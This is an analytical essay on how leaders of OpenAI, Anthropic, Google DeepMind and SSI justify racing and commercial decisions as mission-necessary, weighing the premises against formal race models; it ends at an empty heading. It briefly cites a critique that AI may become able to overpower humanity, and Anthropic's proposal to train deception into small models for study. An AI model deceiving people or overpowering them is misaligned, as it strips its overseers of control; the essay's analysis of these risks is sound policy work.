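# How AI lab leaders justify commercial and racing decisions as necessary to the mission

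## Background: AI companies founded on a mission, and what they need to survive

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most capable models at any given time, and the few companies that make them, are called the frontier. All three companies began with a public mission, either to build advanced AI safely or to see that it benefits everyone. All three now depend on billions of dollars a year and compete to release the strongest model. Their leaders have often said that the mission requires this, because a company that wants AI to go well must be among those building it, which takes a great deal of money. Critics dispute this, and some doubt that the leaders mean it.

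### Three companies and their purposes

DeepMind started in 2010. Its successor, Google DeepMind, says it took "an interdisciplinary approach to building general AI systems", meaning systems that can learn many kinds of task. Google bought the company in 2014, and the terms of the sale included an ethics board. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the combined lab, which says its purpose is to build the next generation of AI "safely and responsibly" and ensure that AI benefits everyone.

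OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. Its mission today is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, which the original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls.

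OpenAI has reworded its purpose many times. At its launch, OpenAI wrote on its website that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely", according to MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The launch statement on OpenAI's site now reads "as possible". The company changed its mission statement six times across nine annual tax filings, Fortune (2026) reported, and the 2025 form does not mention safety. OpenAI replied that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". The software developer Simon Willison, who compared the filings year by year, found that an outdated line about financial return was still there in 2021, two years after OpenAI had set up its for-profit arm. A mission statement alone is therefore weak evidence of what anyone at a company intends.

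Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei left partly because he thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to safety. Anthropic's 2021 incorporation papers gave its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions changed to "for the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

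Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's for-profit arm has been one since October 2025. Such a company can make profits and pay them out, but its directors have to weigh more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, the company must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its charter. The directors must therefore weigh the mission, but they need not put it first on any given question. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, said the form "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together", but a duty to balance the two can't guarantee that, and would be unnecessary if they never conflicted. Axios' *Anthropic IPO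 storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount Anthropic's stock because of this possible conflict.

Anthropic has added a further check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to stockholders.

### What the frontier costs

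Developers make a model by running vast numbers of calculations on specialised chips, and more calculation has so far produced better models fairly predictably. A company that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep buying more computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion and the running cost at $0.9 billion a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the 2026 rate, the $124 million that Anthropic (2021) announced as its first large funding round would last a little over a day.

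AI companies spend most of their money on compute. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 expenses totals about $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for compute to run the models for users, and $2.9 billion for staff. Few people know how to train models at this scale, so the companies bid against each other to hire them.

The training run that produces a finished model accounts for a surprisingly small share of an AI company's research spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final runs behind the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. A competitor who can see what worked at the frontier can copy it for a fraction of the cost. Much of the expense therefore comes from being first, and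 someone who defends it as necessary to the mission has to show that the mission requires being first, or nearly so.

AI labs get their money from four sources. DeepMind relies on its parent company, Alphabet, one of the largest cloud companies, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects will together put $770 billion into capital spending in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade outside investors, and Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Customers are the third source, and a fast-growing one. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Epoch AI researchers You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI's revenue at over $40 billion a year in August 2026 and cited a press report of $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July. The fourth source is public shareholders, to whom Anthropic filed to sell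 stock in October 2026.

A company's need for outside capital can change quickly. By Parekh's account of the filing, Anthropic spent about $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the company still had $131 billion of the money it had raised. It had also committed to buying about $800 billion of compute in future. So a company's claim that it must raise more money may be true in one year and doubtful in another, depending partly on how much compute it has already decided to buy.

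Everyone who supplies money expects something for it. Investors want a return, customers want products, and a parent company can set its subsidiary's priorities. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said it capped shareholders' returns to avoid an incentive to capture value without limit and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

### The necessity argument

The necessity argument is the claim that a lab can fulfil its mission only if it stays at the frontier, raises large sums or releases products quickly. OpenAI's Charter states that to be effective at addressing AGI's impact on society, the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and talented people, and created its for-profit arm to raise the money "while still serving our mission". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*,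 defends releasing models step by step, arguing that society needs to contend with each level of capability as it arrives.

Altman's reasoning, on its own, supports taking small steps, which can be slow. It supports speed only if one also assumes that capabilities will advance anyway, so that holding a model back makes the next jump bigger.

In practice, these demands lead to one another. Staying at the frontier takes capital, investors want revenue, revenue requires products, and products sell best when the model behind them is among the strongest. An employee or regulator who accepts that a careful lab must be at the frontier will find it hard to reject the other demands. But a lab can accept one demand without accepting them all. When OpenAI sought billions of dollars in 2019, it also said that it could do the most good by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial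 products". Leaders also don't always present the commercial route as desirable in itself. In STVP's *Corporate structure for AI companies* (2024), a recorded talk from Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an OpenAI speaker says it would be preferable, in a certain sense, for the company to remain a nonprofit until its mission is complete, and gives the cost of data centres as the obstacle.

### Whether it is sound, whether leaders believe it, and whether it matters to what they do

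People arguing about these companies tend to conflate three questions: whether the necessity argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows; whether the leaders who make it believe it; and whether it changes their decisions.

Suppose the chief executive of an imaginary lab tells the staff, "We have to launch this model in spring, or we can't pay for our safety research." If we assume for simplicity that the research is worth the risk of the launch, the argument is sound if the lab needs a spring launch to pay for the research, and sincere if the chief executive believes that it does.

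| | Without the launch, the money would run out | The lab already has enough money |
|---|---|---|
| **The chief would call off the launch if the money were there** | Sincere and sound | Sincere but unsound: the chief has misread the accounts |
| **The chief would launch anyway, to beat a rival** | Rhetorical but sound: the reason is true, and the launch does not depend on it | Rhetorical and unsound |

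A justification is sincere, in this sense, if leaders believe it and would change their decision if they found it false. It is rhetorical if they give it to win support for a decision that they made, and would stand by, for other reasons. Leaders can therefore believe a justification and still use it rhetorically. The chief in the bottom left of the table, for example, may believe everything they say about the money, but they made the decision because of the rival.

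Leaders sometimes say in advance what would change their minds. When OpenAI took Microsoft's investment in 2019, its co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company would license technology to fund its work on AGI, "so we can fulfill our mission", and would refuse any licence that went against the mission. A sincere justification would include a condition like this, but only an actual refusal, at some sacrifice to the company, would show that the condition had any force.

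Self-persuasion, which falls between sincerity and rhetoric, is coming to believe a position because one gains from it or has to defend it. Suppose the chief first wanted to beat the rival, then spent six months telling the board and the staff that the company needed the money, and ended up convinced. She is no longer misleading anyone, and she might even call off the launch if someone showed her a full bank account. But she came to the belief because of what she wanted, and she is unlikely to check the balance herself. From outside she looks very much like a sincere leader, and asking her would not help, because she would give the same answers as one. Anthropic has allowed that something similar may be true of itself. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the company's reasons for expecting rapid and momentous progress in AI, then adds that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development".

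A company can also drift towards a belief without any individual changing their mind. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, observes that OpenAI's founding statement was bound to attract people who already thought AGI was credible enough to require decisive action. Their presence made the company more likely to act as if AGI were near, which drew in more people with the same view. Even if they are all sincere, their agreement is weaker evidence for the strategy than it appears, because most people who disagreed never applied.

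### Why the staff matter

AI companies can buy chips, but they cannot rely on money to keep researchers, who are few and have other offers. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic earns roughly $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million, more than any technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies. These averages do not measure any one employee's worth, but they show how much business depends on a small workforce.

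Many of these employees joined for the mission, and the companies used it to recruit them. In its launch statement, OpenAI said of its goal and nonprofit structure, "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." By 2019 it was also offering "startup-like equity." Employees may now have both reasons to stay, and it is hard for anyone, perhaps even them, to tell which one keeps them there.

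Staff can also leave together. The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic, a rival company, had raised $124 million by May 2021. A leader planning a big funding round or an early release therefore needs the staff's support. The necessity argument is well suited to winning it, because leaders can use it to present the commercial work as part of the mission employees joined for. Anthropic's share offering also gives employees a class of stock with votes on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

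### What different kinds of evidence can show

Much of what these companies do could be motivated by either the mission or self-interest. *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues approvingly that every move Anthropic makes can be explained by self-interest and also serves the mission. If so, those moves cannot reveal which motive is at work, and the useful evidence comes from cases where the two motives would lead to different choices. Formal models can test whether a careful company at the frontier would lower the risk, given certain assumptions, but they can't show what anyone believes. Case histories show what leaders did when keeping a promise would have hurt the company. Private emails and sworn testimony record what leaders said away from the public, though still to people they wanted to persuade, and a securities filing contains statements for which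 the company is legally liable. Psychological experiments can establish how readily people talk themselves into a position that benefits them, but not whether a particular executive has done so. Resignations and open letters show what insiders think, and insiders know more than outsiders and often own shares. Audits compare promises with conduct. The most telling acts are costly signals, which are acts that an insincere leader would have to sacrifice too much to imitate.

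## The argument as the companies have stated it, premise by premise

### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, the year before it created its for-profit arm. In it, OpenAI says that it must be on the cutting edge and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient", but does not explain why they would be. It may have meant that only the organisation that builds AGI can decide how people use it, in which case a lab would have to win the race or come very close. Or it may have meant that governments and other labs take advice only from people who know the technology at first hand, in which case being near the front might be enough.

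The rest of the Charter suggests that OpenAI did not think it had to build AGI first. It would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI, and it feared that late-stage development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

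This promise limits the necessity argument because it describes a situation in which staying in the race would no longer serve the mission. But the limit is loose. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to success. A company could keep such a promise and still compete indefinitely if it never judged a rival careful enough to help. OpenAI also left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave no guidance for a field in which several labs approach AGI at once.

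The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but the principles Altman published in April 2026 do not repeat the promise. He writes that "no AI lab can ensure a good future alone", and he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, which a company can do while continuing to compete.

Altman also gives a different reason for spending money. He attributes "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" to a belief in "universal prosperity", which in his view requires AI that is cheap and plentiful. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the principles as also justifying OpenAI's business decisions. Altman may be as sincere about this reason as about the earlier one, but it justifies much more spending. A lab needs a very good model to gain influence over AGI,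 but it can always use more data centres if its goal is to give everyone plenty of AI.

### Anthropic's two statements

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic based its argument mainly on the needs of safety research and made no case for selling products. It said that a major reason for its existence was the need to study safety on frontier systems, which requires an institution that can work with large models and also puts safety first. It acknowledged "a difficult trade-off": research meant to improve safety must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems "far behind the frontier".

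More than three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) put more weight on influence over other companies. He argued that the odds of disaster depend on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed like those of a dice roll, so a company that chooses well can lower the risk from its own models and, by its example, from everyone else's. He considered a halt to AI development infeasible. He also considered it undesirable, because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

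### Six premises

None of these texts sets out the whole argument. Put together, they rest on six premises, all of them empirical.

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Someone will build powerful AI anyway. | Other developers stop when one of them does, or governments enforce a limit. |
| 2. Who builds it affects the risk. | Careful and careless developers end up with equally safe, or equally dangerous, systems. |
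| 3. Safety research needs frontier models. | Methods that researchers develop on smaller models keep working on the largest ones, or outsiders can do the same research on someone else's frontier model. |
| 4. Rivals and governments listen only to leaders. | They adopt safety practices from universities, nonprofits or labs well behind the frontier. |
| 5. Leading takes a great deal of capital. | A lab with little money matches the best models. |
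| 6. Raising that capital takes products. | Investors or a parent company keep a frontier lab going while it sells nothing. |

Even if all six premises are true, it does not follow that a careful lab should be at the frontier. A leading lab also pushes its rivals to go faster, so its supporters have to show that the good it does outweighs the harm from the extra speed. Formal models of AI races are attempts to weigh these two effects.

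### "Someone else will do it"

The first premise predates OpenAI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a campaign letter against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes an email from the company's founding period. The email's writer thought that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and concluded that if it was "going to happen anyway", someone other than Google should do it first.

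The trouble with this reasoning is that the founders of any new lab can use it to justify starting one. OpenAI's founders could apply it to Google, and Anthropic's founders could apply it to OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, could have applied it to all three when he co-founded another lab devoted to safety in 2024. Each new lab adds a competitor for the others to worry about, which makes the premise a little stronger for the next founder.

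Suppose five labs would each be glad to stop if the other four did. Each can truthfully say that its own departure would change very little, so all five carry on. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes earlier work in which Amanda Askell and colleagues describe the race to the bottom on safety as this kind of collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each participant believes it is better off defecting.

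A defender can reply that the argument justifies entry only by those who are more careful than the existing labs. That is true, but founders judge their own carefulness, and few people start an AI company expecting to be reckless. Amodei's reply about authoritarian states is stronger, because an agreement among American labs would not bind a foreign government. It shows that somebody would probably keep building, but not that they would build as fast, and much of the risk depends on speed. Amodei now wants governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, which would make little sense if nobody could affect that pace.

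The law is also part of what makes AI seem inevitable. Felstead, a legal scholar, explains that labs could cooperate by, for example, agreeing to pause when models cross certain safety thresholds, but that fear of antitrust action may deter them from trying. In 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators to clarify what safety coordination the law allows. If companies keep racing partly because they are afraid to make an agreement, a legislature could weaken the first premise by changing the law.

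### How much the builder matters

Anthropic's *Core views* describes three scenarios, and the second premise matters mainly in one of them. If AI turns out to be easy to make safe, the stakes of anything Anthropic does are, in its words, "(fortunately) much lower". If safety is essentially unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI, however careful they are. A careful builder makes the most difference in the intermediate scenario, where safety is hard to achieve but possible with effort.

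Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenario is to gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and then "sound the alarm". But it concedes that the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A company might therefore carry out most of this strategy before discovering that it was a mistake.

*Anthropic & Dario's dream*, a critical essay on an online forum, presses this point while accepting that Anthropic is honest. It argues that at some moment AI will go from being unable to overpower humanity to being able to, and that developers will get one attempt at the transition, since nobody can try again after a fatal mistake. Raising capabilities gradually, testing each model and studying its internal workings may all reveal that something is wrong, but not how to fix it. The essay adds that Anthropic has not explained exactly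 what evidence would lead it to call for a halt, and that after a serious warning it might ask for more testing and keep scaling.

Anthropic also develops training techniques meant to make models behave better, as the essay acknowledges, so the charge that its methods only detect problems goes a little too far. Nobody has shown that these techniques will still work on systems far more capable than any tested so far, and the two sides' opposing views on this are mostly guesses. Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". A sincere justification should include a condition like this, but he does not say what would change his mind.

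### Safety research away from the frontier

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for thinking that safety research needs large models:

- The most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its answers against written principles.
- Researchers need to see how methods and models change with scale.
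- If large models prove very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence of it.

Much safety research nevertheless needs no frontier model, and some of the best examples are Anthropic's own. Its researchers studied small language models and found an internal mechanism that seems to drive much of their ability to learn from the text they are given. Anthropic also proposed training harmful traits, such as deception, into small models so that it could study the traits safely, a kind of experiment for which frontier models are unsuitable. It said that it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

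The four reasons are also better arguments for having access to large models than for owning one. Anthropic responds in a footnote that querying another company's model is not enough, because research on a model's internals, or on how further training changes it, requires systems developed in-house. But this research requires the model's parameters and permission to retrain it, and another developer can supply both. Developers who publish their models' parameters already do so, though those models may not be the strongest. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. If companies extended such access from testing models to retraining them, researchers could study frontier models without helping anyone compete to build them.

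They would have to be willing, whereas a lab that owns its model does not need permission. Anthropic's other reason was that it wanted an organisation that knows how to put new safety research into working systems quickly, which would be harder for outsiders to provide. So the third premise is partly right. It justifies having some safety-minded people at the frontier and a company staying fairly close to it, but it gives no reason to be first.

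### The race to the top

The case for being first comes from the fourth premise, and Anthropic's version of it is the race to the top. Amodei says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to induce them at other companies, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

One way Anthropic could influence other companies is by publishing safety techniques that they then adopt. In *Anthropic*, his notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak asks why they would pay any attention, and he thinks Anthropic left this unanswered. They have an obvious motive when a technique also improves the product, and Anthropic has said that its alignment techniques are often "economically valuable". They have much less motive to copy a precaution that only costs money. So if a rival adopts Anthropic's training methods, that is weak evidence that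 it would also copy a decision to delay a release.

Frontier companies also have reasons to publish less. OpenAI said in its 2016 and 2017 tax filings, which Fortune reviewed, that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". By the time of the Charter, it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but it expected sharing safety research to become more important.

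Amodei describes the talent channel in the most detail. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever such a candidate accepts, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X.

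This mechanism is believable because researchers are scarce and companies that lose them want to know why. But Amodei does not give an example of X or name a company that changed, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. A rival might also copy what is most visible to candidates, such as a published policy, and leave out the expensive part. Someone could test the claim by asking recruiters at other companies what candidates told them and what changed afterwards.

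Customers and the media provide a similar channel, though Amodei says only that this happens "sometimes". A company that loses a contract because the buyer preferred a rival's safeguards has a reason to improve its own. The last channel is public information, since governments and citizens can oversee the whole industry better if a lab publishes detailed analyses of the risks from its models.

None of these channels requires the best model. In a footnote, Amodei says that the race to the top still works "to some extent" for a company that is not leading, only less powerfully. He therefore holds a weaker form of the fourth premise, that leading companies have more influence. This is more plausible than the strict form but justifies less, because the extra influence has to outweigh the downside of leading. Amodei acknowledges that downside, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

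The benefit and the harm of leading therefore grow together, and the argument depends on which grows faster. Amodei thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes but that its record "validates the overall strategy", and he notes that it has sometimes given up revenue or part of its lead for the mission. Those sacrifices are evidence of how much Anthropic cares, but they don't show how much its presence has sped up everyone else. Matuschak complained that *Core views* did not discuss incentives, even though the company, its funders and its employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate. Amodei's essay acknowledges the tension, but the people weighing the two effects still gain from concluding that the benefit grows faster.

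Even if rivals do adopt safety policies like Anthropic's, they may be responding to the same laws rather than to Anthropic's example. Felstead observes that the EU's AI Act raises the minimum safety standard for several companies at once, by requiring those with the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them. He adds that fear of costly regulation can give a company a profit motive for safety. A defender of Anthropic could answer that legislators find it easier to require a practice once a successful company has shown that it works, so the law is a result of the race to the top. Similar policies would fit either explanation, but if Anthropic's example is the cause, we should expect rivals to copy its particular practices before any law is likely, and to keep them where no law applies.

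Having influence can also be dangerous. *Anthropic & Dario’s dream* argues that policymakers find Anthropic's position much more credible than a flat denial of risk, and that this makes it a more effective argument against a pause. Readers who think a pause is unnecessary will not see this as a harm. But the fourth premise is only about gaining influence, which lowers the risk only if the advice is good.

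### Capital, products and Safe Superintelligence

The fifth premise is the best supported of the six, given the cost of computing power. The sixth is more doubtful. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license its technology rather than build a product, which it said "would mean changing our focus", in a passage quoted by Willison. DeepMind had dealt with the problem differently, by selling itself to Google.

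Sutskever co-founded the lab Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and announced it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system far more capable than people. It also says its business model insulates its work from short-term commercial pressures, but it still plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that safety stays ahead.

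According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia in July 2026. It had about 50 employees and, more than two years after its founding, had released no model, product or paper. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia* says that AI startups normally have to show investors at least one of these. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that SSI says Nvidia's money will let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months.

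So a lab can raise billions without a product, at least if one of the best-known researchers in the field runs it. No one knows yet whether it can reach the frontier that way. SSI's total funding would have covered Anthropic's 2025 research computing nearly twice over, but it is less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The comparison is a little unfair to SSI, because part of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, a cost that a lab without products avoids. FutureSearch forecasts that SSI won't have a frontier-class model until around April 2031, but says the company is hard to forecast.

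SSI has not escaped pressure altogether. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported an estimate that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards launching a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, said that a first model was about to appear, but none did. If the report is right, SSI has so far resisted pressure that a company in need of revenue might have given in to. Sutskever had already become less strict about releases, at least in principle. FutureSearch cites an earlier interview in which he said that even going straight for superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually.

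SSI can do without products partly because it forgoes most of the race to the top. It has no customers to tell its rivals what they value, and it has published no safety methods for them to copy or risk analyses for the public to read. It can still compete for staff, but candidates have little to go on except Sutskever's reputation and a short statement of intent. A lab that accepts the fourth premise may therefore want products even when it does not need the money, because customers give it a way to influence other companies. That would be a reason to sell something, but not by itself a reason to sell as much as possible or to release each model as soon as it is ready.

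## Formal models: does a careful company at the frontier lower the risk?

Simple arithmetic shows how much harm from speeding up rivals would cancel the benefit of having a careful company at the frontier.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on which company is in the lead when AI becomes powerful enough to cause one. The chance is 15% if the careful company leads and 30% if any other company does. The careful company can stay behind the frontier, where it still has a 10% chance of ending up in the lead because its rivals might stumble, or it can join the race, which raises that chance to 30%.

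- If it hangs back, the risk is (0.10 × 15%) + (0.90 × 30%) = 28.5%.
- If it joins, the risk is (0.30 × 15%) + (0.70 × 30%) = 25.5%.

If nothing else changes, the careful company lowers the risk from 28.5% to 25.5% by joining. But if the extra competition speeds everyone up and multiplies the risk from every possible leader by about 1.12 (28.5/25.5), that benefit disappears.

The break-even point moves a lot when the assumptions change:

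| Change to the example | Risk if the company hangs back | Risk if it joins, before any speed-up | Break-even value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 28.5% | 25.5% | 12% |
| The careful company is only slightly safer (25% instead of 15%) | 29.5% | 28.5% | 3.5% |
| Joining gives it a 60% chance of leading | 28.5% | 21% | 36% |
| Once it joins, rivals copy its practices and their risk falls to 25% | 28.5% | 22% | 30% |
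| Once it joins, competition makes it less careful and its own risk rises to 25% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 0% |
| AI is ten times less dangerous (1.5% and 3%) | 2.85% | 2.55% | 12% |

The last row shows that the break-even point depends on how much safer the careful company is than the others and how much joining improves its chance of leading, not on how dangerous AI is. So a leader who argues that a careful company must join the race because AI is terribly dangerous hasn't shown that these two differences are large enough for joining to lower the risk.

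Anthropic's race to the top corresponds to the fourth row. Even a modest influence on rivals lowers the risk a lot in this case, because a rival will probably lead whether or not the careful company joins. The fifth row is less favorable to Anthropic. If competition makes a company careless enough, joining does not lower the risk, even if no rival speeds up.

The example is weak because it assumes a value for *a*. Race models are meant to improve on this by letting companies choose how fast and how carefully to work, given what they stand to gain.

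### More competitors, less caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model, *Racing to the precipice* (2013), through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

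A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues use "enmity" to set how much it values a rival's success. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is a little more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

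safety = μ / (e × n),

where n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. (Safety cannot go above 1.) With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 1/5, and it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take complete precautions.

Enmity complicates the necessity argument. A lab has high enmity if its founders think that even a rival's working AI would put the wrong people in charge, or if they fear authoritarian states. Such beliefs give a company a reason to join the race, but if its rivals feel the same way about it, they all take fewer precautions.

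More teams nearly always make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and with many teams a weak one is unlikely to win. More information also tends to increase the danger. If two teams with μ and e equal to 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to skimp on safety to stay ahead.

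All the teams in this model have the same motives, and none can stay out of the race. The model can therefore show how competition makes teams less cautious, but not whether a company with better motives would lower the risk by joining.

A more recent paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Adding firms again increases both speed and risk. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though the one that achieves AGI should expect to be worse off for it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

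This shows how a chief executive could sincerely warn of catastrophe while spending billions on AI. But it does not vindicate the necessity argument, because these firms join to win a prize for themselves, and their joining makes everyone less safe.

### How much racing costs

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the harm in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on making models more capable. Each spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up, which takes time.

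The labs go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future earnings of all three, but each lab considers only its own losses when deciding how fast to go. A lab that arrives earlier also has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize, even though the industry gains nothing when one lab takes the prize from another.

Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in danger a lab would need to accept one more month of delay. Labs deciding together would accept the month if it lowered the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least 0.0025. A racing lab would require a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much, and most of the difference comes from the prize.

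In the model, the racing labs put half their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint earnings, they would do almost no capability research, finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe. Even a rule that could delay them by no more than a year would cut the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

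The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would behave as assumed. The model's contribution is the size of the gap between racing and coordination. That gap shrinks but remains if AI is less dangerous to begin with. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

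If a careful lab persuades all its rivals to raise the share of compute they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 53.6%. It doesn't fall further because being safer lets the labs go faster. They raise the share of compute they use for research from 50% to 75%, taking it from customers. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. So a race to the top in safety could do real good and still leave most of the danger in place. The same is true of voluntary agreements that do not limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026.

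Gan's results for different numbers of labs give a rough idea of how large a might be:

| Labs in the race | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Going from two labs to three raises the risk by about 40%, far more than the 12% that cancels the benefit in the worked example. Going from three to four raises it by less than 10%, because by then the labs are already putting almost everything they have into speed. If reality is anything like this, the founders of an early lab have a weaker case for joining than the founders of a late one, who can say more truthfully that everyone is already racing as fast as they can.

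The comparison is loose because Gan's labs are all equally careful, so the model includes the harm from an extra lab but not the benefit of a safer one. Gan also assumes that extra labs don't change the total danger at a given speed. When he instead lets each lab add its own danger, each may slow down, but the overall risk still rises as labs join in every case he calculated.

### When companies can respond to each other

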